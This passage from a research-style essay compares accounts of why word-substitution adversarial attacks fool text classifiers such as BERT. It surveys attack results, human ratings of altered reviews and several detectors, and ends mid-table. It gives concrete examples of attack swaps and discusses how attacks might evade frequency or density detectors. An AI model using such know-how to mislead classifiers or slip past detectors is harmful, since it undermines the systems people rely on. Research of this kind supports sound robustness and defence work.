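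Rarity alone does not fool the model, though. The first two methods in the table both choose which words to replace at random and use almost equally rare substitutes, but accuracy was 87.3% after the first and 41.5% after the second. The only difference is that the second uses the classifier's confidence to choose each synonym. PWWS lowered accuracy at least as much with substitutes that were more common than the random ones.

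Rare wording still leads to more mistakes. Random swaps raised the share of mistakes from 6.6% to 12.7%. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of rarity from that of editing. They randomly substituted words in each IMDb test review to make two versions, one with more common wording than the original and one with rarer wording. Classifiers did about as well on the version with more common wording as on the original, but worse on the one with rarer wording.

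Lu and colleagues also counted pairs of neighbouring words, which capture some of the context that single-word counts miss. Across six attacks, three kinds of classifier and two datasets, 91.3% of adversarial texts had a lower average word frequency than the original, and 93.5% had a lower average pair frequency. In one of their examples, an attack changed "impressed" to "stunning", so that small children "will be stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word in the training data, but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there. The dice model can't account for such missing pairs, because it draws each word separately.

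### Detecting attacks by word frequency

If attacks insert rare words, a defender can look for them. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that works in three steps:

1. Find every word in the text that is rarer than a set threshold, and replace it with its most frequent near-synonym if that word is commoner.
2. Run the classifier on the text before and after these replacements.
3. Flag the text as adversarial if the classifier's confidence in its first answer falls by more than a set amount.

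In one example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative. The detector replaced the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa again classified the text as positive with 99.9% confidence.

On IMDb, the detector caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS examples and 81.5% of those from the genetic attack, while wrongly flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On single sentences from film reviews, it caught only 65.6% and 57.0% respectively. Putting the common words back raised the classifier's accuracy on PWWS-altered IMDb reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%.

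That recovery doesn't prove that rarity caused the mistakes, because the most common synonym of an inserted word is often the original word, and restoring the original would undo any attack. The detection rates are more informative. If adversarial texts were typical reviews, a rule this simple could not separate most of them from unaltered ones. But the rule still missed nearly a quarter of the PWWS examples and flagged about one in eleven ordinary reviews.

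An attacker could try to evade the detector by using only substitutes as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the attacks became much less successful. They point out that the restriction also leaves fewer candidates to choose from, so it's unclear how much of the drop in success was due to frequency.

### When people choose the words

People who replace words by hand usually pick from their own vocabulary. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to try to fool RoBERTa on 170 IMDb reviews (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 2021). The participants could replace single words but not add or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt they saw how the model's confidence had changed, and the interface highlighted the words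 that mattered most to its prediction. Other crowdworkers then judged the sentiment and naturalness of the resulting texts.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, later compared the words that people and algorithms had chosen, using only texts that had kept their original sentiment. The table combines the two studies:

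| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the model | Of these, kept their sentiment | Fall in log frequency | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.6 | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 1.5 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 2.5 | 515 |
| SemPSO | 100% | 82% | 2.4 | 140,956 |

People's substitutes were typically 1.8 times rarer than the original words, a fall of about 0.6 in natural log frequency, whereas TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer. Normal word choice would produce roughly the same fall as people's substitutes did. If a writer has to replace "dull", "boring" or "tedious" and picks one of the other two in proportion to its usual probability, the average fall is 0.58, using invented probabilities. The close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a fall of this size doesn't require unusual vocabulary.

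Natural word choices can therefore fool an accurate model, which is consistent with the on-manifold account. The participants fooled RoBERTa on about 83 of the 170 reviews. By the judges' ratings, roughly 48 of these kept their sentiment, a little over a quarter of the total. The true share of reviews with a nearby version that fools the model and keeps the sentiment could be higher, since nobody can try thousands of combinations by hand.

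The low number of queries also suggests that some of these mistakes are not extremely rare among the versions a person would think of. But we can't turn this number into an error rate, because the participants had feedback and were trying to cause mistakes. The count of 11 also leaves out the queries the researchers needed to work out which words to highlight.

Common words didn't clearly make the texts read more naturally. On a five-point scale, judges rated the successful human-made texts 0.50 points less natural than the originals, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler and 0.17 for SemPSO. The differences between people and algorithms were not statistically significant. One participant changed "it boggles the mind" to "it amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest". Both new words are common, but "amazes the mind" is not an idiom, and "simplest" does not mean "dullest".

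### Which substitutes a writer would accept

Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021), in *Swords*, came closest to asking the question that the dice model raises. They gathered about 61 possible substitutes for each of 1,132 words in context, drawing on a thesaurus and on people's earlier suggestions. They then asked annotators whether they would consider using each substitute if they were the author of the sentence.

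On average, only 4.1 of the 61 candidates were accepted by most annotators, and 21.4 were accepted by at least one. In "her straightforward honesty", 80% of annotators would have used "sincere" or "genuine" in place of "straightforward", and 60% would have used "clear". Only 10% would have used "honorable", although the thesaurus lists it.

This counts against treating a thesaurus entry as a set of realistic options. But the study also gives the on-manifold account some support. Of the substitutes that most annotators accepted, 42.5% came only from the thesaurus, so none of the six people who had earlier suggested words from memory had suggested them. Words found only in the thesaurus were also more often uncommon than words that came only from memory. So people accept some words that they seldom produce, as the on-manifold account requires.

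With about four acceptable substitutes per word, a filter that kept the five best candidates could nearly satisfy the dice premise. But embedding similarity is a poor filter. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the embedding table that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for a wrong sense. When BERT filled in the blank left by the original word, its top 30 suggestions contained an average of 0.08 synonyms for the right sense. The 0.22 figure is lower than the 4.1 substitutes per word in *Swords* partly because the *Swords* annotators could accept any word that suited the sentence, not just WordNet synonyms.

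### Swaps that change the correct label

Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so a person might well call the new sentence negative too.

If the substitution changed the review's correct label, BERT's new answer was right. Stutz and colleagues require the correct label to stay the same, so under their definition the altered review isn't an on-manifold adversarial example, however natural it is, and BERT's answer can't be a generalisation error. Yang and colleagues' definition would still count the review as an on-manifold adversarial example.

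Conversely, a substitution can preserve the label but produce text that people would not write. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which BERT classified as negative. The new phrase is arguably still praise, so BERT was wrong, but it is doubtful that any reviewer would write it.

The largest study of both conditions is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They asked 378 people to judge short reviews, some unaltered and others altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Each participant labelled the sentiment and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. The table gives the results for four of the attacks and for all nine together:

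| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| SemPSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers disagreed with the official label on one in nine unaltered reviews, so only disagreement above that rate is evidence that an attack damaged the text. The excess was about 17 percentage points for the nine attacks together and 25 for SemPSO, but TextFooler's excess of three points was not statistically significant. SemPSO's texts also raised the most suspicion. That attack matters most here because it takes its candidate substitutes from HowNet, as Yang and colleagues did, but does not apply their filter.

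Readers accepted 78.6% of unaltered texts as human writing, but only 39.7% of altered ones. These rates put a rough upper limit of about half on the share of altered texts that are fully natural. That is the share (39.7 divided by 78.6) if readers accepted natural altered texts as often as unaltered ones and rejected all the rest. If they also accepted some unnatural texts, the share would be lower.

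This ceiling may be too low for IMDb reviews of normal length. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and deliberately included some with up to 40% of the words changed. Readers were more suspicious of texts that had been changed more, and the attack by Yang and colleagues changed only four or five words in about 215. But the amount of change did not affect whether readers gave the original label.

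Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached much harsher conclusions in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed crowdworkers an 11-word fragment before and after a single swap and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 standing for "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5. The figure was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, another attack that uses BERT to suggest words.

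Most attacks make several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap preserved the meaning. If each TextFooler swap independently has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, an attack with three swaps has a 1.4% chance (0.24³) of being valid. Averaging over the number of swaps that each attack made, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid.

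This is compatible with the finding by Dyrmishi and colleagues that 86% of TextFooler examples kept their label, because the two studies measured different things. A text's meaning can change without changing its label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday". That changes a fact, but a news story about football would still be about football.

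The on-manifold account only requires the label to stay the same. The estimate of 96% to 99% is therefore a strong objection to calling these attacks synonym substitutions, but a weaker one to calling their results generalisation errors. How much the meaning can change without changing the label depends on the task. In an example from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), BERT-Attack changed the number of legs of Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, from eight to six. This should not affect the label in topic classification, but it does in fact-checking, because it makes a true claim false.

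Ratings also depend on how researchers word the question. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals and got average scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 on two datasets. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two passages similar if they differ by only a few words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler scored 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure", while the genetic attack scored 2.70.

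### What happens under stricter rules

If most successful attacks depend on bad substitutes, they should fail once the rules exclude those words. Morris and colleagues tested this. They had run an automatic grammar checker on texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack and found that 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. Some were errors that people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick".

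A stricter version of TextFooler required each substitute's embedding to be much more similar to the original word's, the altered sentence to stay closer to the original, and the grammar checker to find no new errors. Judges now agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. Guessing would tell altered sentences from real ones 50% of the time, and judges could still do so 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% under the looser rules.

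The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb, from 86.6% to 10.6% on one-sentence film reviews, and by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets tested. The rule on the similarity of individual words mattered most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews, whereas dropping the grammar rule raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.0%.

This is strong evidence that most of TextFooler's successes depended on loose synonyms. The share of reviews that have a natural version nearby that fools BERT could still be higher than 13.9%, because strict rules also remove good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that people considered some swaps valid even though their similarity was below the new threshold. A weak search is probably not the main reason for the low rate, since the genetic attack searches more thoroughly and did only slightly better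 than TextFooler under the strict rules on one-sentence reviews (12.0% against 10.6%).

The rules also let through some ungrammatical swaps. Chiang and Lee found that a word's embedding is often closer to its own inflected forms than to its synonyms, so raising the threshold favours swaps such as "recommends" for "recommend". The grammar checker was supposed to catch these, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, it reported only 0.97 errors per text.

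Checking the similarity of whole sentences did not help much either. The sentence model gave about the same score whether a word was replaced with an antonym or a synonym, presumably because the rest of the sentence was unchanged.

Even so, some attacks that succeed under strict rules look like genuine generalisation errors. This stricter attack swapped "film" for "films" in the advice to "skip the film". The new sentence is grammatical, a reviewer could have written it, and it's still negative.

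### Newer attacks and rewriting by language models

Attacks from 2024 to 2026 that swap single words still have these problems. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers, contains two typical examples. TextFooler changed "the model" to "the paragon", which is close to one sense of "model" but absurd in a paper on machine learning. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads well but means the opposite.

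Substitutes from language models tend to fail in the second way, because a model trained to fill blanks suggests words that fit the sentence, whether or not they mean the same thing as the originals. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that used such a model and could also delete words. In a manual check, only 7% of the attack's texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), texts from a combination of attacks scored well on automatic measures of meaning, but human annotators found that only 11% preserved the original meaning.

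*LBA* (2026) presents an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the predicted label and can make few queries, and uses GPT-4o to judge the altered texts. On one-sentence film reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66% of the altered texts and judged only 38% of them fluent. The four older attacks tested scored lower on both measures. GPT-4o's label matched the official one for 91.5% of the unaltered sentences, so the attack had changed or obscured the sentiment of perhaps a quarter of the texts.

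Large language models can instead rewrite a whole phrase or passage so that the new words fit together. *Q-FAKER* (2025) does this and reports that its four human judges found the texts natural and close in meaning to the originals. The results are not always so good. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* includes the acceptable "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism", but also "hannah and her sisters is an american 1986 american movie".

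The best ratings come from *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tested detectors of AI-written text. Six frontier language models altered 16,000 human-written texts using 36 methods. Depending on the method, 42.3% to 78.2% of the altered texts fooled at least one detector. Three annotators checked 300 of the altered texts and found at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the original topic.

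Staying on topic is a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. Whether a text is AI-written depends on who produced it, so a rewrite can change the correct label without changing what the text says. The result shows that fluent texts can fool current classifiers, which supports the general idea behind the on-manifold account. It is weaker evidence about word substitution, because a model that rewrites a passage can reorder or restructure it, and most of its rewrites would lie outside the perturbation space Ω(X).

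## Evidence that adversarial texts leave the manifold of embeddings

BERT classifies a review from an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that it computes from the whole text, so a review could look ordinary to people and still have a very unusual embedding. The case for the off-manifold account of text rests mostly on this possibility. Its supporters argue that the embeddings of natural texts occupy a small region of the vector space, and that attacks push texts out of that region, much as attacks on images push pictures off the image manifold.

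### Measuring the distance to natural embeddings

Nobody can write down this region directly, so Nguyen and Luu estimated it from examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial embeddings, and the other learns to distinguish them from the embeddings of real reviews. As both improve, the artificial embeddings grow more like the real ones. The set of all embeddings the generator can produce is then used as an estimate of the manifold.

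Earlier studies had found that the embeddings of natural texts form separate clusters. An ordinary GAN also produces embeddings in the gaps between these clusters, because its generator is a continuous function, and if its random inputs fill a connected space, its outputs form a connected set. Nguyen and Luu instead used InfoGAN, a variant whose generator G takes a list of random numbers z and a code c that selects one of several separate pieces of the manifold. For BERT on IMDb, z had 40 numbers and c had 50 possible values.

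To project a new text onto the learned manifold, their method

1. computes the text's embedding t,
2. uses another network, trained along with the generator, to predict which piece c the embedding belongs to,
3. draws several random lists z, computes G(z,c) for each, and keeps the output closest to t, written t̂.

The text's distance to the manifold is then d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖, the length of the straight line between the two vectors.

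Nguyen and Luu compared this distance for three groups of IMDb texts: unaltered test reviews, adversarial versions from BERT-Attack, and control versions with about as many words replaced by random synonyms. The unaltered and randomly altered reviews had almost identical distances. The adversarial ones were clearly further away for all three language models tested, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The control versions show that replacing words does not by itself move a text off the learned manifold.

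If adversarial embeddings are off the manifold, moving them back might undo the attack. Nguyen and Luu therefore gave the classifier t̂ instead of t. BERT's accuracy on IMDb rose from 2.3% to 44.2% under TextFooler and from 1.0% to 33.7% under BERT-Attack. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 92%, whereas some other defences lowered it.

These gains are large, but the distances are stronger evidence of where adversarial texts lie. An attack selects word swaps using small changes in the classifier's confidence. Projection may hide those changes by moving many similar embeddings to the same few points, which would protect the classifier even if the embeddings had never left the manifold.

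Nguyen and Luu also tried to get closer to the original embedding by drawing more candidates for z or adjusting z step by step, but accuracy under attack stayed the same or fell. They suggest that the closer points came from parts of the generator's range where embeddings of real texts rarely fall.

Even with the defence, TextFooler fooled BERT on about half of the reviews the model would otherwise have labelled correctly. After projection, the classifier sees only embeddings that the generator can produce, which lie on the learned manifold by construction. An attack can therefore succeed without leaving this manifold. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* had already reported something similar for a search confined to a learned manifold, which found errors in machine translation and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

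### Masking words and refilling them

A masked language model learns to fill in blanks in ordinary text, so it contains information about what natural text looks like. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to detect adversarial texts. The method blanks out each word of a text in turn, fills the blank with each of RoBERTa's three top predictions, and runs the classifier on every refilled version. It flags the text if a large share of these versions get a different label from the text itself.

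A review of 200 words has 600 refilled versions, so if 60 of them change the label, the score is 0.1. Masking only the 30% of words that most affect the classifier's output saved computation and worked about as well.

Natural texts mostly scored close to zero, while adversarial texts had a wide range of higher scores. Zhang and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of adversarial texts a detector catches with the share of texts it flags that are adversarial. Against TextFooler on BERT, their detector had an F1 of 94.7 out of 100 for IMDb and 98.5 for news stories, compared with 86.7 and 86.8 for a detector based on word frequency.

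Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that refilling a word moves the text back towards the manifold of natural language, which makes little difference if the text was already natural. But the score only counts label changes, and a text changes label easily when the classifier is nearly undecided about it. They themselves say that TextFooler's texts are easy to detect because they stay near the decision boundary.

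Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measured how far the embedding moved instead of whether the label changed. They masked words one at a time in texts that had fooled RoBERTa or DeBERTa, a related model. Masking a word moved the embedding about 1.9 times as far in an adversarial text as in a natural one. The ratio was almost the same when they chose the words at random, although an attack leaves most words unchanged. So the whole text is unstable, and the odd swapped words are not the only cause. Tuck and Verma also connect this instability to the decision boundary, where a small change in the input can have a large effect.

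### Attacks stop at the decision boundary

A standard attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its final text has usually only just crossed the classifier's decision boundary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that detectors had been relying on this closeness to the boundary. They examined a detector from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), which fits a probability distribution to the embeddings of each class and flags texts in regions of low density. Most of the adversarial texts it caught were ones for which the classifier gave two labels similar probabilities. It tended to miss texts that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

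Yin and colleagues then continued the attacks until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label, or 70% for SNLI. They chose these thresholds so that the classifier's average confidence would be about the same on adversarial texts as on natural ones. In one news story about Cisco, the ordinary attack changed "company" to "firm" and stopped with the classifier 63% confident in a wrong topic. The longer attack changed "announced" to "mentioned", "years" to "decades" and "center" to "centre", and reached 95%.

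The table shows the share of TextFooler's texts that each of three detectors caught while wrongly flagging at most 10% of natural texts. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary attacks on BERT, and the second is for high-confidence ones. SST-2 is another collection of one-sentence film reviews.

| Detector | SST-2 | News stories | Yelp reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of embeddings | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% | 46.3% → 43.1% |
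| Classifier's confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% | 56.7% → 26.8% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% → 41.9% | 76.1% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 40.2% → 44.1% |

Against ordinary attacks, the density detector did no better than flagging texts on which the classifier had low confidence, except on news stories, where it did slightly better. This is a serious problem for the off-manifold account, because it suggests that low density in the embedding space may be little more than another sign of low confidence.

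Yin and colleagues go further and say that the density detector did worse than random guessing on high-confidence texts, since its F1 fell below 50 on SST-2 and Yelp. But 50 is the wrong benchmark. If a detector catches a share t of adversarial texts and wrongly flags 10% of an equal number of natural ones, then

F1 = 2t / (t + 1.1)

A detector that flags 10% of texts at random catches 10% of the adversarial ones, which gives an F1 of about 17 out of 100. To reach 50 by guessing, it would have to flag half of all natural texts. The density detector's F1 of 45 on SST-2 corresponds to catching 32% of adversarial texts, about three times the chance rate.

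In the cases where its F1 fell below 50, the density detector still distinguished adversarial texts from natural ones better than guessing would. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial text a more suspicious score than a random natural one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and the density detector's was between roughly 73% and 85% in these cases.

It's unclear how much of that remaining signal comes from the manifold. On the high-confidence TextFooler texts, confidence alone had an AUC of 81.9% for SST-2 and 87.1% for Yelp, compared with 81.5% and 82.7% for density. Confidence can still separate these texts from natural ones because the researchers matched only its average, not its whole distribution. Most natural texts probably have a confidence well above 90%, with a few low-confidence texts bringing the average down, whereas the attacks stop soon after they reach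 90%.

Yin and colleagues' own detector provides better evidence. It masks random words to see how far the classifier's confidence falls, and switches off random parts of the network to see how much the output varies. It caught 62% of the high-confidence TextFooler texts on SST-2 and 73% on Yelp, compared with 31% and 66% for the confidence detector. BERT's predictions on adversarial texts therefore seem more fragile than its confidence scores suggest, as one would expect if the texts were in a region where BERT had little training data.

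Many of the texts this detector missed were no longer adversarial examples, because the word substitutions had changed their correct label. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest words, turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen", and a reader would agree with the classifier's new label. Among BAE's SST-2 texts, people gave the opposite label to 60% of those the detector missed and 14% of those it caught. Excluding the texts whose label had changed raises the detection rate from 46% to about 65%. Including these invalid examples therefore makes adversarial texts look harder to tell from natural text than they are.

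### Why distance and indecision go together

Fine-tuning may explain why low density and low confidence are so hard to separate. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa embeds texts like its training data close to the centre of their class. With two classes, this gives two tight clusters with a gap between them.

Suppose the centres of the two clusters are 10 units apart and most texts lie within 1 unit of a centre. A text halfway between the centres is 5 units from each, far from most natural texts. The classifier is also least sure of the label there. An attack that moves a negative review towards the positive cluster and stops when the label changes will leave the review in this gap, where it is unusual by any measure of distance.

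Another experiment by Nguyen and Luu is consistent with this. They replaced InfoGAN with an ordinary GAN that could also produce embeddings in the gap between the clusters. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changed, from 92.15% to 92.04%, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. A natural explanation is that the ordinary GAN could reproduce an embedding in the gap, leaving the error uncorrected, while InfoGAN had to move it into a cluster. Nguyen and Luu did not repeat their distance measurements with high-confidence attacks, so those measurements may also reflect the gap.

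### How unusual the texts are as strings

Perplexity, the third detector in the table, avoids this problem because it depends only on the words. A language model reads a text and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If the text has n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is higher when the words are more surprising. Yin and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, a 2019 language model unconnected to the classifier under attack.

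Perplexity detected fewer adversarial texts than density did under ordinary attacks, but its detection improved on all four datasets when the attacks aimed for high confidence. Those attacks often have to replace more words, which makes the changes easier to detect with a language model. On the high-confidence TextFooler texts, perplexity's AUC was between 79% and 94%, within about one and a half points of the density detector's on every dataset. A language model that did not use BERT's embeddings could therefore separate these texts from natural ones about as well as the density detector, which did.

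This counts against the view that the altered texts are typical of what people write. But perplexity missed more than half of the ordinary TextFooler texts on three of the four datasets. It did worse against BAE, whose substitutes fit the surrounding words better, catching between 20% and 31% of those texts.

Perplexity is also poor at detecting a few swapped words in a long text, because it averages over every word. If one word in a 20-word sentence becomes 100 times less probable, and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 26%. Four such swaps in a 200-word review raise it by only 10%, which could easily be less than the normal difference between two reviewers' writing. A method that looks for individual odd words should do better.

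*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects adversarial texts using a network trained to spot replaced words in ordinary sentences, where a second network had swapped about 15% of the words for plausible alternatives. The trained network found the words that attacks had changed more reliably than a method based on the classifier's own gradients, although it had not been trained on adversarial texts. The swapped words can therefore often be identified as out of place from the text alone. RTD-Guard's final decision is less informative because it also depends on the classifier. The method masks the most suspicious words in every text and flags the texts where the classifier's confidence changes a lot, which again makes it more likely to flag texts near the decision boundary.

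### The missing comparison with natural mistakes

The classifier mislabels every adversarial text in these experiments but labels nearly all the natural texts correctly. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the attack or simply from the classifier being wrong. To tell which, one would need to know how far mislabelled natural texts lie from the manifold.

If adversarial texts are ordinary generalisation errors, they should resemble natural texts that the classifier gets wrong. If attacks move texts off the manifold of natural embeddings, adversarial texts should lie further from it than natural texts that the classifier gets wrong with the same confidence.

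In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) argue generally, for images and malware, that detectors pick out inputs that are difficult for the model. All adversarial inputs are difficult by definition, but only a few natural ones are, so a detector of difficulty will look like a detector of attacks. They also point out that natural mistakes can come with high confidence, though less often.

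No study seems to have compared natural mistakes with word-substitution attacks in this way, although the data to do so exist. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* describes two common ways to build a test set for detectors. In one of them, the natural half includes texts that the classifier got wrong, and flagging one of these texts counts as a false alarm.

This can hide what a detector is detecting. BERT mislabels about 8% of unaltered IMDb reviews. A detector that flagged all of those mistakes, along with 2% of the reviews BERT got right, would have a false alarm rate of just under 10%. By the usual standard it would be a good attack detector, even if it could not tell attacks from natural mistakes at all.

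The comparison may be missing because researchers built these detectors for security, where natural mistakes are a nuisance. *MagNet* (2017), an early manifold-based defence for images, excludes natural mistakes from its definition of adversarial examples, partly because collecting them would be laborious for an attacker. This exclusion makes sense for designing a defence, but it removes the cases that would help decide between the two accounts.

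The closest available evidence comes from work on predicting a model's ordinary mistakes. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) measured how far each test text's embedding lay from the nearest class centre, adjusting for how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. On three text classification tasks, this distance identified ordinary mistakes better than the classifier's confidence did.

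One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. To imitate help from a human expert, the researchers replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct labels for the 20% of texts that an improved version of the distance measure ranked as most doubtful, and accuracy reached 95.2%. If the classifier started at about 88% accuracy, as a similar version did, those texts contained almost three fifths of its mistakes.

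Natural texts that a model misclassifies also tend to lie far from the training embeddings. This weakens distance as evidence that adversarial texts leave the manifold. A review that someone really wrote is on the data manifold by definition, even if BERT mislabels it, so if a distance measure puts many such reviews outside the manifold, it isn't locating the edge of natural text. But Vazhentsev and colleagues did not measure any adversarial texts, which could still lie further out than the misclassified natural ones.

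### Ordinary words, unusual embeddings

The two accounts can both be right about the same review, because they partly describe different spaces. Yang and colleagues' claim is about text space, meaning whether a person could have written the altered review, while Nguyen and Luu's is about embedding space, meaning whether the vector that BERT computes for the review resembles those of other reviews.

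Suppose that each synonym swap moves a review's embedding one unit towards "positive" or one unit towards "negative". Ten random swaps mostly cancel out, so the embedding typically ends up about three units (the square root of ten) from where it started. An attacker picks ten swaps that all push towards "positive", so the embedding moves ten units. In both cases, each replacement could be an ordinary word. This would produce the pattern Nguyen and Luu found, in which random synonyms leave the distance unchanged and an attack increases it.

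A combination like the attacker's would be rare among the reviews people write, and a rare kind of review is likely to be missing from the learned manifold. Nguyen and Luu learned the manifold from about 22,500 reviews, after setting aside a tenth of the training set. If one review in 100,000 is of a certain kind, there is about an 80% chance that none of the 22,500 is. The embedding of such a review could then lie far from the learned region even though people do write reviews like it. Yang and colleagues say that the texts that fool BERT are rare, which is consistent with all of Nguyen and Luu's distances.

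Whether an embedding is unusual also depends on the model that computes it. Yin and colleagues attacked an LSTM on SST-2 and again tried to detect the altered texts. The density detector had an F1 of 15.6 against TextFooler, about what guessing would give. Perplexity had an F1 of 75.8 on the same attack, so the texts were noticeably odd as strings, but the density detector could not pick this up from the LSTM's internal representation.

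The tight clusters in fine-tuned language models may account for the difference. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* found them in RoBERTa but not in a convolutional network, an older type of classifier. If so, the evidence for the off-manifold account may not apply to classifiers whose embeddings have a different shape. The evidence would still help anyone defending a BERT classifier, who only needs a signal that works for that model.

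### Whether embeddings form a manifold at all

All of this assumes that natural embeddings lie on something like a smooth surface. Nguyen and Luu's method cannot test that assumption, because a generator returns a nearest point for any embedding, whatever shape the real data have.

Robinson and colleagues applied a test to single tokens that can reject the hypothesis that embeddings lie on a smooth surface. The test plots the logarithm of the number of neighbours within some distance of a token against the logarithm of that distance. A smooth surface gives a straight line whose slope is the surface's dimension, so a clear change of slope at a short distance counts against the hypothesis. In GPT-2, the points for the token "#" were consistent with a single slope of about 53, but the slope for "¢" changed at a distance of about 3.9.

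They also tested a looser assumption, which lets a token's surroundings have more dimensions close to the token than further away, as might happen if small variations surround a simpler overall shape. Under this assumption, the slope may fall as the distance grows but must not rise. GPT-2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B each had tokens that violated even this version, whereas Pythia6.9B violated only the stricter one. The tokens that failed in GPT-2 can occur only at the start of a word, and nearly all of those in Pythia6.9B were fragments with little meaning of their own.

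These results do not refute Nguyen and Luu, because the two studies examined different kinds of embeddings. Robinson and colleagues tested the fixed vectors that a model assigns to single tokens before it processes any context. Nguyen and Luu used vectors that the last layer of a fine-tuned model computes from a whole review. Robinson and colleagues warn in a footnote that embedding each token separately is not the same as embedding the whole sequence.

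The evidence of structure is better for whole texts. A low-dimensional space through the class centres approximated the fine-tuned RoBERTa's embeddings well, because the embeddings lay close to the centres and there were far fewer classes than dimensions. With two classes, as on IMDb, that space is the line through the two centres. But this structure comes largely from the labels used in fine-tuning, so an embedding far from both centres may be better evidence that BERT has difficulty choosing a label than that no one would write the review.

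## What the account predicts about accuracy, training and newer models

If the texts that fool a classifier are ordinary generalisation errors, anything that reduces generalisation error should leave fewer of them to find. This suggests three predictions:

- A more accurate classifier should be harder to attack.
- Training on synonym swaps that keep the correct label should not make a classifier less accurate on unaltered texts, and may make it more accurate.
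- As language models improve, ordinary rewording should cause fewer errors, although a search may still find some.

The off-manifold account gives no particular reason to expect attack success to change with accuracy, because test accuracy doesn't measure how a model performs on texts outside the manifold. In Stutz and colleagues' image experiments, only on-manifold attacks became less successful as test error fell.

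### Accuracy and attack success

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on two classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM, which is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The BiLSTM started from ready-made word embeddings but had none of BERT's training on general text.

| | IMDb | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
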